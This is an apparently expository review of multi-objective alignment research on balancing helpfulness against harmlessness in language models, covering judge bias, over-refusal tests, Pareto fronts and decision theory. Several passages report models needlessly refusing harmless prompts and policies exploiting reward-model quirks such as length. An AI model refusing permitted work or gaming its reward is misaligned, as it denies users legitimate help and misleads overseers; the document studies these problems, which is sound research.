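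A system can also set the weights without asking anyone for them. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that calculates the worst-case weights as it generates text, which protects whichever goal is doing worst. This took less than 4.5% longer than comparable methods with fixed weights. In the locked-house example, choosing the response with the highest minimum score selects the careful answer, which scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. But adding 3 to every helpfulness score would make the refusal win, even though a Bradley–Terry model treats the old and new scores as equivalent. The developer would therefore still set the trade-off by choosing where each scale starts.

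## Measuring the trade-off, and what distorts the measurements

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have other models judge which method better balances helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of these judges are closely related to the models that supplied the training signal.

### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

The cheapest judges are learned reward and cost models, such as the pair that Dai and colleagues released. They become unreliable when researchers use the same model for training and judging. Suppose one answer deserves a 3 and gets a 3, while another deserves a 2 but gets a 3.5 because it contains a phrase the reward model overrates. Training favours the second answer, so the score from that same model rises by half a point even though the answer's quality has fallen by one point.

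Switching to a judge closely related to the model used in training only partly helps, because models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If both labelled careful advice about a lock as unsafe, as the cost model did in Pandit and colleagues' example, the judge would score the policy's extra refusals as improvements.

Some researchers use separate models to train or select responses and to evaluate them. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) uses a small classifier to select responses during generation, but never to report safety. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) adds judges that played no part in training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), however, the same version of Claude rewarded helpfulness in training and judged how harmful the answers were, so the researchers had a DeepSeek model judge 300 of the requests again. The two judges had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement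 and 1 is perfect agreement, and the comparisons between models came out the same.

Agreement is sometimes lower. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) reports kappas between −0.01 and 0.45 for judge models rating response quality on a set derived from XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

A judge's instructions also affect the results. Zhou and colleagues instruct their helpfulness judge to ignore harm and to "try to avoid giving the same score", and *OrthAlign* (2025) and other later work reuse their prompt. Because the prompt discourages ties, the judge may pick a winner between two equally useful answers. In its tests, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* instructs the judge, GPT-5.1, to put harmlessness first, which amounts to a trade-off weight of unknown size.

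People can check a judge by rating a sample of responses themselves. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.786 against 0.807 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it seemed to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than people did, so the authors trust it only to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

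### Refusals, and scores that depend on the competition

A test of only dangerous requests can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has this weakness. XSTest (2023) therefore includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (2024) has about 80,000 harmless prompts that language models rewrote from harmful ones. On both tests, refusing a harmless prompt counts as an error.

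These tests can change which method looks better. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, preference vectors looked worse than a rewarded soup on harmlessness alone, but refused only about half as many harmless questions. The locked-house question would fit poorly in either test, because whether a refusal is needless depends on who is asking.

Hypervolume, the area that a front dominates, summarises many scores in one number, but it depends on a reference point. *Which Preferences to Train On?* places this point slightly below the worst score that any compared method got on each goal, so adding a bad method to the comparison can change the ranking of the others. Suppose one method produces a single balanced model that scores (3, 3) on the two goals, and another produces two extreme models that score (5, 1) and (1, 5). Measured from zero, both methods have a hypervolume of 9. If a third method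 moves the reference point to −1 on both goals, the extreme pair has a hypervolume of 20 and the balanced model has 16.

A plain average is no more reliable. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) combines three scores into one but calls the result "a coarse summary" because the scores come from different scales and judges.

### Can a developer predict which goals conflict?

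Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements that need few resources could predict a trade-off before training. The first is the *preference-pair conflict rate*, the share of response pairs, excluding ties, for which the two goals favour different responses. The second is the correlation between the two goals' scores on the starting model's answers to the test prompts. Goals with a high correlation and a low conflict rate should improve together.

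They then trained models with MODPO, which builds the trade-off weight into the DPO loss, on seven pairs of goals, each of which included helpfulness. Four pairs came from HelpSteer, where people scored the responses, and three came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored them. For response length, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. ArmoRM, the public reward model with 19 outputs, scored answers to 400 prompts.

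Many of the trained models wrote very long, repetitive text, so Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition. The fourth column below gives their own count for the original answers. The last column counts every case in which both average scores rose under the new settings, even slightly.

| Goal paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved | With repetition control |
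|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All 5 | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All 5 | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 | All 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | None | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None | All 5 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 0.88 | 0.16 | None | All 5 |
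| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None | None |

The predictions worked well for HelpSteer on the original answers. Correctness and coherence improved along with helpfulness at every weight, while training for shorter answers produced a clear trade-off. The predictions failed for UltraFeedback, where the second goal got worse at every weight despite the high correlations.

Much of that failure came from length and repetition. Some UltraFeedback models averaged about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. Repetition control cut the average length by 59% and raised both scores by more than 0.1, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed. With this control, honesty and instruction following improved along with helpfulness, but honesty rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 and truthfulness still fell.

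Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback track length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites related evidence that a reward for length alone recovers most of the improvement from RLHF for helpfulness. But the new settings changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length. ArmoRM may just score repetitive answers lower, or the new answers may really be better. A different judge would be needed to tell which.

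Controlling repetition also weakens one of the successful predictions. Longer answers correlated negatively with helpfulness, yet with repetition controlled, both goals improved at every weight. The two measurements are useful as warnings, but eight settings and one training run per model are too few to make them reliable forecasts.

### Reusing models on helpfulness and harmlessness

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested ways to avoid training a new model for every weight, this time on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models at six helpfulness weights from 0 to 1, and five more at the weights in between as targets. They tried to match each target by picking the nearest of the six models, picking the nearest of only three models, or averaging the parameters of its two neighbours. The table shows each method's average distance from the target model, leaving out the middle target, which was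 one of the three models.

| Method | Gap in reward | Gap in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Average of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

For scale, moving all the weight from harmlessness to helpfulness raised the reward from −2.24 to 8.48 and the cost from −2.37 to 13.20. Averaging came closest overall, but it missed the target's reward at 0.9 by about 2 points.

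That miss may be due more to the target than to averaging. The target was trained with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness, which should have made it more helpful than the model trained at 0.8, but its reward was lower (4.75 against 5.80). Random variation between training runs is a likely cause. The averaged model had a reward of 6.81 and a cost of 12.42, against a cost of 11.97 for the target. If reward is weighted by 0.9 and cost is weighted by 0.1 and subtracted, the averaged model scores 4.9 and the target 3.1, so the averaged model was arguably better. All these scores came from the released reward and cost models, which were trained on the same family of data as the policies.

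### Is the trade-off in the goals or in the training?

Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable with any training method. Full instructions for getting past a lock are more useful than a partial answer, but also more dangerous. However, a model that refuses to explain how to stop a computer program is less helpful and no safer. Better training could prevent this second kind of loss, but averaging results over many prompts mixes it with the unavoidable kind.

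Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, measured how much the training data contribute to the trade-off. Helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, some goals conflicted in 12% to 18% of pairs, depending on how many goals they counted. They then trained models on equally large sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicting labels. The Pareto front worsened as the share of conflicting pairs rose, both for MODPO and for averaging the parameters of separate DPO models. At 90%, the averaged models were hardly better than the model before training.

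This makes sense for a loss that adds the two goals together, because with equal weights, opposite labels on one pair act like a tie. But removing the conflicting pairs also reduced the effect of changing the trade-off weight on the model. In the locked-house example, a model could still learn from a filtered dataset that the careful answer is better than a response that is both less useful and less safe. But the dataset would contain nothing about how to choose between the careful answer and the full instructions.

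Xu, Tong and colleagues' *Reward Consistency* (2025) also selects data this way, favouring pairs in which the same response is better on every goal. Li and colleagues instead try to replace the conflicting pairs. Their method, SIPO, trains one model per goal, mixes the models' output probabilities to write new responses, and uses the same mixture to criticise and revise them. It keeps a new response only if it scores higher than both original responses on every goal, according to the models' own implicit rewards. Further DPO training then teaches the models to prefer the new response to both originals.

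On BeaverTails, SIPO raised the average helpfulness score by 2.1 and the harmlessness score by 3.0 compared with the baselines. Applying it to pairs without conflicts did not help. The filter was imperfect, because the new responses were much safer than the originals but scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the more helpful originals.

SIPO also has no solution for the hardest pairs. If one original response gives full instructions and the other refuses, a new response must be more helpful than the instructions and safer than the refusal. The careful answer is neither more helpful nor safer, so a filter that judged both perfectly would reject it.

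### Breaking the "ceiling"

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, conclude that dangerous prompts limit how well any response can do on both safety and helpfulness. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt from one model. On dangerous prompts, over 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more did not improve the distribution of scores. The lack of improvement is weak evidence for their conclusion, because drawing more responses from an unchanged model should improve only the best response found, not the overall distribution.

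Their remedy, MORA, combines a dangerous request and an unrelated harmless one into a single message. A language model writes four versions of the message, and the policy answers each eight times. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labels the answers safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores them. MORA keeps the version with the widest gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as a DPO pair. In the main experiments, 5,856 of these pairs replaced the ordinary safety data.

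The table shows results for a Llama 3 model. Harmlessness is the share of safe responses on AdvBench, and helpfulness is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The two models trained on a single goal are from a related experiment that used HelpSteer2 instead of UltraFeedback for helpfulness data.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
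| Safety data only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness data only | 30.00% | 68.32% |
| MO-ODPO, with trade-off weights in the prompt | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| RSDPO-W, with pairs selected by reward | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

The paper gives MORA's average as 86.67%, but the two figures average 87.84%, so its lead is slightly larger than reported.

Llama Guard both selected MORA's training pairs and judged harmlessness in the test, so the safety figure is partly circular. Training only on safety data made the model worse at following ordinary instructions, and MORA avoided this while keeping the model safe on AdvBench. At least some of the usual trade-off therefore comes from the model refusing prompts when refusal serves no purpose.

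This doesn't remove the conflict within a dangerous request. A good answer to one of MORA's combined messages helps with the harmless half and declines the other, but the locked-house question has no harmless half. The test also measures helpfulness and harmlessness on different prompts, so a model could do well on both by helping with everything that sounds ordinary and refusing everything that sounds dangerous.

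Conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can also weaken the reward model, before policy training begins. *Understanding helpfulness and harmless tension in reward models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) found that reward models trained on both goals often did worse than models trained on one. Using separate reward models avoids this problem, but the policy must still be trained for both goals.

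### What a fair comparison would need

To compare a fixed formula, a constraint, parameter averaging and an adjustable weight fairly, researchers would need to give each method the same starting model, the same data and a similar amount of tuning, train it several times, and report the spread. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* ran each method three times and reported the fastest run, because identical REINFORCE settings converged at very different speeds. This treats the methods equally but hides how often each one converges slowly.

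The test prompts should include ordinary requests, dangerous ones and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and every response should get both a helpfulness and a harmlessness score. At least one judge should come from a different model family and have no connection to the training data. People should rate a sample of the responses, with ties allowed. Evaluations should also report response length and repetition, since these reversed several of Tsoi and Dönmez's results.

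The same weight has different effects in different methods, so researchers should compare helpfulness at the same measured rate of harm, not at the same weight. Safe RLHF produces one model for each limit on harm, while an adjustable method covers many settings. A useful test is whether any setting makes the adjustable method both more helpful and less harmful than the Safe RLHF model.

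## What a Pareto front leaves unranked, and who then decides

When developers compare two finished models, they often find that one is more helpful and the other less harmful. They can use a weight, a limit or a formula to decide which is better. Pareto-front alignment instead aims to find every model that no other model dominates and let someone choose among them later.

### A ranking with gaps

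One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Dominance therefore ranks only some pairs, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls a partial ordering. None of the three locked-house responses dominates another: the full instructions (A) have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, the careful partial answer (B) has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, and the refusal (C) has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2.

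Adding objectives leaves more pairs of models unranked. If scores on different objectives were unrelated, then with two objectives, one of two randomly chosen models would dominate the other in half of comparisons. With ten, the largest number Zhong and colleagues tried with Panacea, this would happen in about one in 500.

In return, dominance doesn't require deciding how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm. Doubling every harm score can change which response has the highest weighted sum, but not which responses dominate others.

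The standard economic theory of choice under risk assumes that a person can compare any two options, a property called completeness. Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without that assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that Aumann used a single utility function that always gives the preferred of two gambles a higher expected value. But the function also ranks pairs that the person left unranked, so we can't tell from it which pairs those were.

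Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, kept the gaps by using a set *U* of utility functions. A person considers gamble *p* at least as good as gamble *q* exactly when every function in the set agrees:

$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

A policy is a gamble over responses. If *U* contains only the reward and minus the cost, this formula ranks policies by Pareto dominance on average reward and average cost. A weighted sum with a positive trade-off weight is a single function of Aumann's kind, since it puts a dominating policy above the one it dominates and also compares the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. One policy dominates another exactly when its weighted sum is higher at every positive weight.

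### What each method ranks

| Method | Pairs of policies left unranked |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, product or gate | None |
| Constraint on average cost | Two policies that both break the limit, unless the developer adds a rule for them |
| Averaged parameters or an adjustable weight | Any two on the front, until someone picks a setting |

A constraint ranks permitted policies by reward and puts them above any policy that breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is zero, one policy always gives A, and another has an average reward of 2 and an average cost of 1. Both break the limit, so the developer needs another rule to rank them. The second policy is better if the developer prefers the smaller excess, but the first is better if they still rank by reward. During training, the Lagrange multiplier provides such a rule by turning the problem into a weighted sum of reward and cost. With a rule for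 these cases, the constraint ranks every pair, although two permitted policies with the same reward tie even if one is safer.

Each model on a Pareto front has usually learned from a complete ranking of responses. A developer who trains six models, each with a different weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness, uses a different ranking for each. Unranked pairs appear only when someone compares the finished models with one another.

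A ranking can also be complete without specifying how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Benavoli and colleagues propose lexicographic utilities, in which a lower goal matters only when options tie on the higher one, so no task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. SafeDPO likewise ranks any safe response above any unsafe one and uses helpfulness to decide the rest. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends such strict priorities where safety or the law requires them.

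### A response that no weight selects

Now suppose the policy can't write B. Its only partial answer is D, which is as useful as B but includes a risky hint, so it has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. A is more helpful than D and C is safer, so none of the three dominates another. But D never has the highest weighted sum, because it beats A only if the trade-off weight is above 1 and beats C only if the weight is below 2/3.

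On a graph of reward against safety, D lies on a part of the front that dips below the straight line from A to C. The midpoint of that line has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.5. A policy that chooses A or C with equal probability achieves these averages, so on average it beats D.

If only averages matter, a developer loses nothing by missing D. Zhong and colleagues proved that weighted sums can recover the whole front if the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and training finds the best policy for every weight. Mixtures then fill in every dent in the front. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* warns that trying many weights can still miss parts of a front, but this is compatible with the proof because it applies where mixtures aren't available. A real network with limited training meets the proof's two assumptions only approximately, though Zhong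 and colleagues call them easy to satisfy.

Economists proved a similar result much earlier. According to Evren, Aumann showed that if someone can choose any random mixture of a finite list of options, every undominated mixture maximises some single function of the kind he used. The original theorem was too broad, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by showing that it holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as average reward and average cost do.

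A policy trained with a KL penalty will still write D sometimes. With β at 1, equal starting probabilities and a trade-off weight of 0.8, the best policy gives A and C 37% of the time each, and D 25% of the time. But no weight makes D the most likely response. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest weighted sum would never choose D from these three. The same is true of a developer who chooses among several finished models by a weighted sum of their test scores.

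### When the average is the wrong measure

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* distinguishes cases where people care about average results from cases where they care about single outcomes. Medical treatment is its example of the second kind. Patients care about their own results, and would probably object if a doctor chose their medicine at random.

Each person who asks about a locked house also gets only one answer, so under the coin toss half of them receive full break-in instructions and the other half a refusal. A developer could reasonably prefer to give everyone D. The average cost doesn't settle which policy is better, because cost mostly reflects how sure annotators are that a response is unsafe, not how much damage it does. If A does ten times as much damage as D and the refusal does none, the coin toss causes five times as much damage on average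 as giving everyone D.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different test for cases where individual outcomes matter. It builds on first-order stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions of outcomes. By this test, neither the coin toss nor D is better. The coin toss sometimes gives a more helpful answer than D and sometimes a safer one, but D is never as dangerous as A or as useless as C.

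It is also unclear whether someone with incomplete preferences has to accept the coin toss. In Evren's example, Klaus is booking a restaurant for a guest whose tastes he doesn't know. One restaurant specialises in vegetarian food, another in meat, and a third serves both but less well. Klaus can't rank any two of them, yet tossing a coin between the two specialists may be better for him than booking the third.

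Harvey Lederman defends a principle, Negative Dominance, that conflicts with this reasoning. It holds that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other. Preferring the coin toss to D violates this principle, because neither A nor C is better than D. Lederman shows that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom that says mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which is better. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence, and a developer who wants to keep D as an option can rely on it.

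### Ranking by the largest shortfall

A developer who wants D to be able to win needs a formula that isn't a weighted sum. The best-known one is Chebyshev scalarisation, which *Divide and Learn* (2026) sets beside the weighted sum. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best value on each objective, here a reward *r*\* of 4 and a cost *c*\* of −2. It then picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

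$$g = \max\{\, w\,|r - r^*|,\; (1-w)\,|c - c^*| \,\}$$

| Response | Shortfall in reward | Shortfall in cost | *g* with *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D, partial answer with a risky hint | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C, refusal | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |

D wins here and for any *w* between about 0.43 and 0.71. Whether it also beats the coin toss depends on the order of the calculation. If we average the scores first, the coin toss has shortfalls of 2 and 2.5, so its *g* is 1.25 and it beats D. If we calculate *g* for each response first, the coin toss averages 2.25 and D wins. The second order suits a developer who cares about each answer separately.

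The formula can give a response the same score as one that dominates it. A response with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1 dominates D, but at equal weights both get a *g* of 1.5, because only the larger shortfall counts. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that the ideal point is also hard to find in reinforcement learning. The paper estimated the point and updated it during training. On fronts with deep dents, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev formula gave the most reliable results of the methods the paper tested.

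A method that can reach every part of the front in theory may still miss some of it in training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods in small test environments. In one with a dented front, the Chebyshev formula found more of the front than weighted sums did, but still missed some solutions. Training with either formula also lost some good solutions it had found earlier. In one test, a method that learns a whole set of undominated options at once settled after 60,000 steps, while the two formulas took 150,000.

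The Chebyshev formula's extra reach may also make little difference when the front is small. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the formula to improve the software around AI agents. On one security benchmark, the front contained only two versions of the software in the early rounds, and by the last round a single version was best on both objectives. The formula still helped because it rejected changes that improved one objective by sacrificing the other.

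Like a weighted sum, the Chebyshev formula ranks every pair of responses. It changes which response on the front wins, but leaves no gaps.

### Unranked does not mean incomparable

Wang argues that a Pareto front can't identify incomparable options, although it seems to allow for incomparability by leaving options that are better in different ways unranked. Two options on a front may be incomparable, but they may also be equally good, or one may be clearly better. His example of the last case is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake counts as an objective, neither option dominates the other, even though the choice is easy.

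In the locked house example, three people would draw the same Pareto front but compare A and B differently. Someone with a trade-off weight of exactly 0.5 scores both at 2.5 and finds them equally good. Someone with a weight of 3 clearly prefers B, and someone with no settled weight may find the two incomparable.

Even a small difference in cost can leave two responses unranked. A response with a reward of 3.9 and a cost of −1.9 is nearly as safe as the refusal and far more helpful. Dominance doesn't rank the pair because their costs differ by 0.1, and a difference that small could easily be an error in the cost model.

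The front also hides any cases where two responses can't be compared on a single objective. The cost model gives every response a number, so it ranks a leaked home address against bad medical advice even if no annotator could. Developers could leave that pair unranked by splitting harmlessness into separate scores for privacy and health, but this would also leave many more pairs unranked, including some that people find easy to rank.

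Wang accepts that Pareto methods are useful for discarding dominated options, which is their usual purpose. He objects that no later step recovers the missing distinction. If the next step is a weighted sum, it treats every remaining choice as having either a best answer or an exact tie.

### Choosing from the front

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, grants that a Pareto front improves on a single score, but argues that multi-objective methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it." He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A system that acts must still follow one policy, and Spizzirri sees three ways to pick it: an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice, or human judgment on every decision, which doesn't scale.

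What the developer chooses determines how far an implicit weighting commits them. Picking B over A and C is consistent with any trade-off weight between 0.5 and 2, so it doesn't settle every other comparison. No weight is consistent with picking D. Picking a whole policy usually commits the developer to much more. When training uses a KL penalty, each weight normally gives a slightly different policy, so a developer who chooses one of these policies also chooses its weight. Spizzirri's objection is therefore strongest against the adjustable models that developers actually train.

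An arbitrary choice is acceptable when every remaining option is acceptable, but a Pareto front doesn't guarantee that. The locked-house front includes both the full break-in instructions and the refusal. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* criticizes treating the front as the goal, because fronts are often too large to compute and can contain options that would serve the user very badly. The guide advises developers to collect what they already know about the user's preferences and use it to narrow the set before anyone chooses.

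In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley argues that AI systems should have partially ordered objectives, which leave some options unranked. He bases this on proofs by ethicists that no complete ranking can satisfy certain strong moral intuitions all at once, and on the observation that people are often torn between goals that they can't reduce to one another. But the proofs don't show that every everyday trade-off is impossible to rank. In the earlier example, most people could quickly rank the answer that is far more helpful and nearly as safe over the refusal.

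Seeing the options first helps whoever eventually has to choose. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access, but it adds transport time and risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules, discarded the dominated ones and plotted the rest by deaths, regional inequality and distance travelled. They left the choice to policymakers, who could see how many more deaths to expect under a fairer rule, which a single score with built-in weights would not have shown.

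Some developers would rather not ask users to choose. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces MOPO, a constrained method that approximates the front and then produces answers without asking anyone for trade-off weights. The choice still exists, but it now depends on how the developer sets up the constraints.

### Several weights that must agree

Wang sketches a way to detect hard choices that a front alone can't identify. An AI system would use several reward models with slightly different trade-off weights, all of them reasonable ways to balance the goals. If every model ranked the same option first, the system would too. Otherwise, it would classify the choice as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

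Here are the weighted sums for the locked house if the reasonable weights on cost are 0.4 and 0.6:

| Response | Weight of 0.4 | Weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A, full instructions | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| B, careful partial answer | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| C, refusal | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The two models rank A and B differently, so the choice between them is hard. Both rank the refusal last, which eliminates it even though it is on the Pareto front. A small improvement to A doesn't remove the disagreement, as expected when two options are incomparable. Raising A's reward to 4.3 changes its scores to 3.1 and 2.5, and the second model still scores B higher. Both models rank A first only when its reward is above 4.4.

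This again ranks options by a set of utility functions, as in Dubra and colleagues' theory. The Pareto ranking requires agreement at every positive weight, while Wang's version requires it only within a chosen range. Narrowing the range leaves fewer pairs of options unranked, and using a single weight ranks every pair.

Wang doesn't test the idea, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. With separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores, it should add almost no time or expense. The difference between two responses' weighted sums changes linearly with the weight, so if the lowest and highest weights rank the responses the same way, every weight between them does too. A developer could therefore use one reward model and one cost model, and calculate each response's weighted sum at just those two weights.

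Near-ties are a bigger problem. Suppose one pancake recipe has a reward of 3.00 and a cost of −5.00, and another has 3.01 and −4.98. The second recipe scores 0.002 points higher with a weight of 0.4, and the first scores 0.002 points higher with a weight of 0.6, so the system would report a hard choice between two nearly identical recipes. To avoid this, it would need a threshold below which it treats options as equal, like the one in the Rao–Kupper model of ties. A and B differ by 0.4 points in each direction, so with a modest threshold the system would treat the recipes as equal but still report a hard choice between A and B.

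Someone also has to set the range, and the right range depends on the units. If every cost doubled and the weights stayed at 0.4 and 0.6, both models would rank B higher and the hard choice would disappear. But people who can't agree on one weight may still agree that some weights are too low and others too high.

Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which assumes that a correct but unknown weight exists and plans for the worst case. In the table, A's lower score is 2.2 and B's is 2.4, so a worst-case rule would pick B. Wang's system would report that the choice is hard and leave it unresolved.

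### Who handles the hard cases

Wang says a system that finds a choice hard could ask a person, pick at random, or deliberate until its own objectives change enough to favour one option. He thinks no current system can do the last the way people do, and warns that a system able to revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

For the locked house, a random pick between A and B would give out break-in instructions half the time. Asking the user wouldn't work either, since a burglar would choose A. The developer or the company running the assistant should therefore decide. They could decide in advance how the assistant should answer this kind of request, which would also avoid the need for human judgment on every decision, a requirement Spizzirri considers unworkable.

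Bao and colleagues argue that multi-objective methods preserve trade-offs but don't make the resulting choice legitimate. They would put firm limits on safety, privacy and legality first, and handle hard cases according to their cause. If information is missing, the assistant should ask for it, decline to answer or refer the case to someone else. If affected groups persistently disagree, the assistant might present several positions, or the developer might involve those groups in the decision.

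The team wrote 91 test prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement or missing information, and gave them to four current models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses fully handled the difficulty as the team intended. Some looked suitably cautious but never asked whether the user had authorisation. Asking would help only a little in the case of the locked house, because a burglar can claim to live there.
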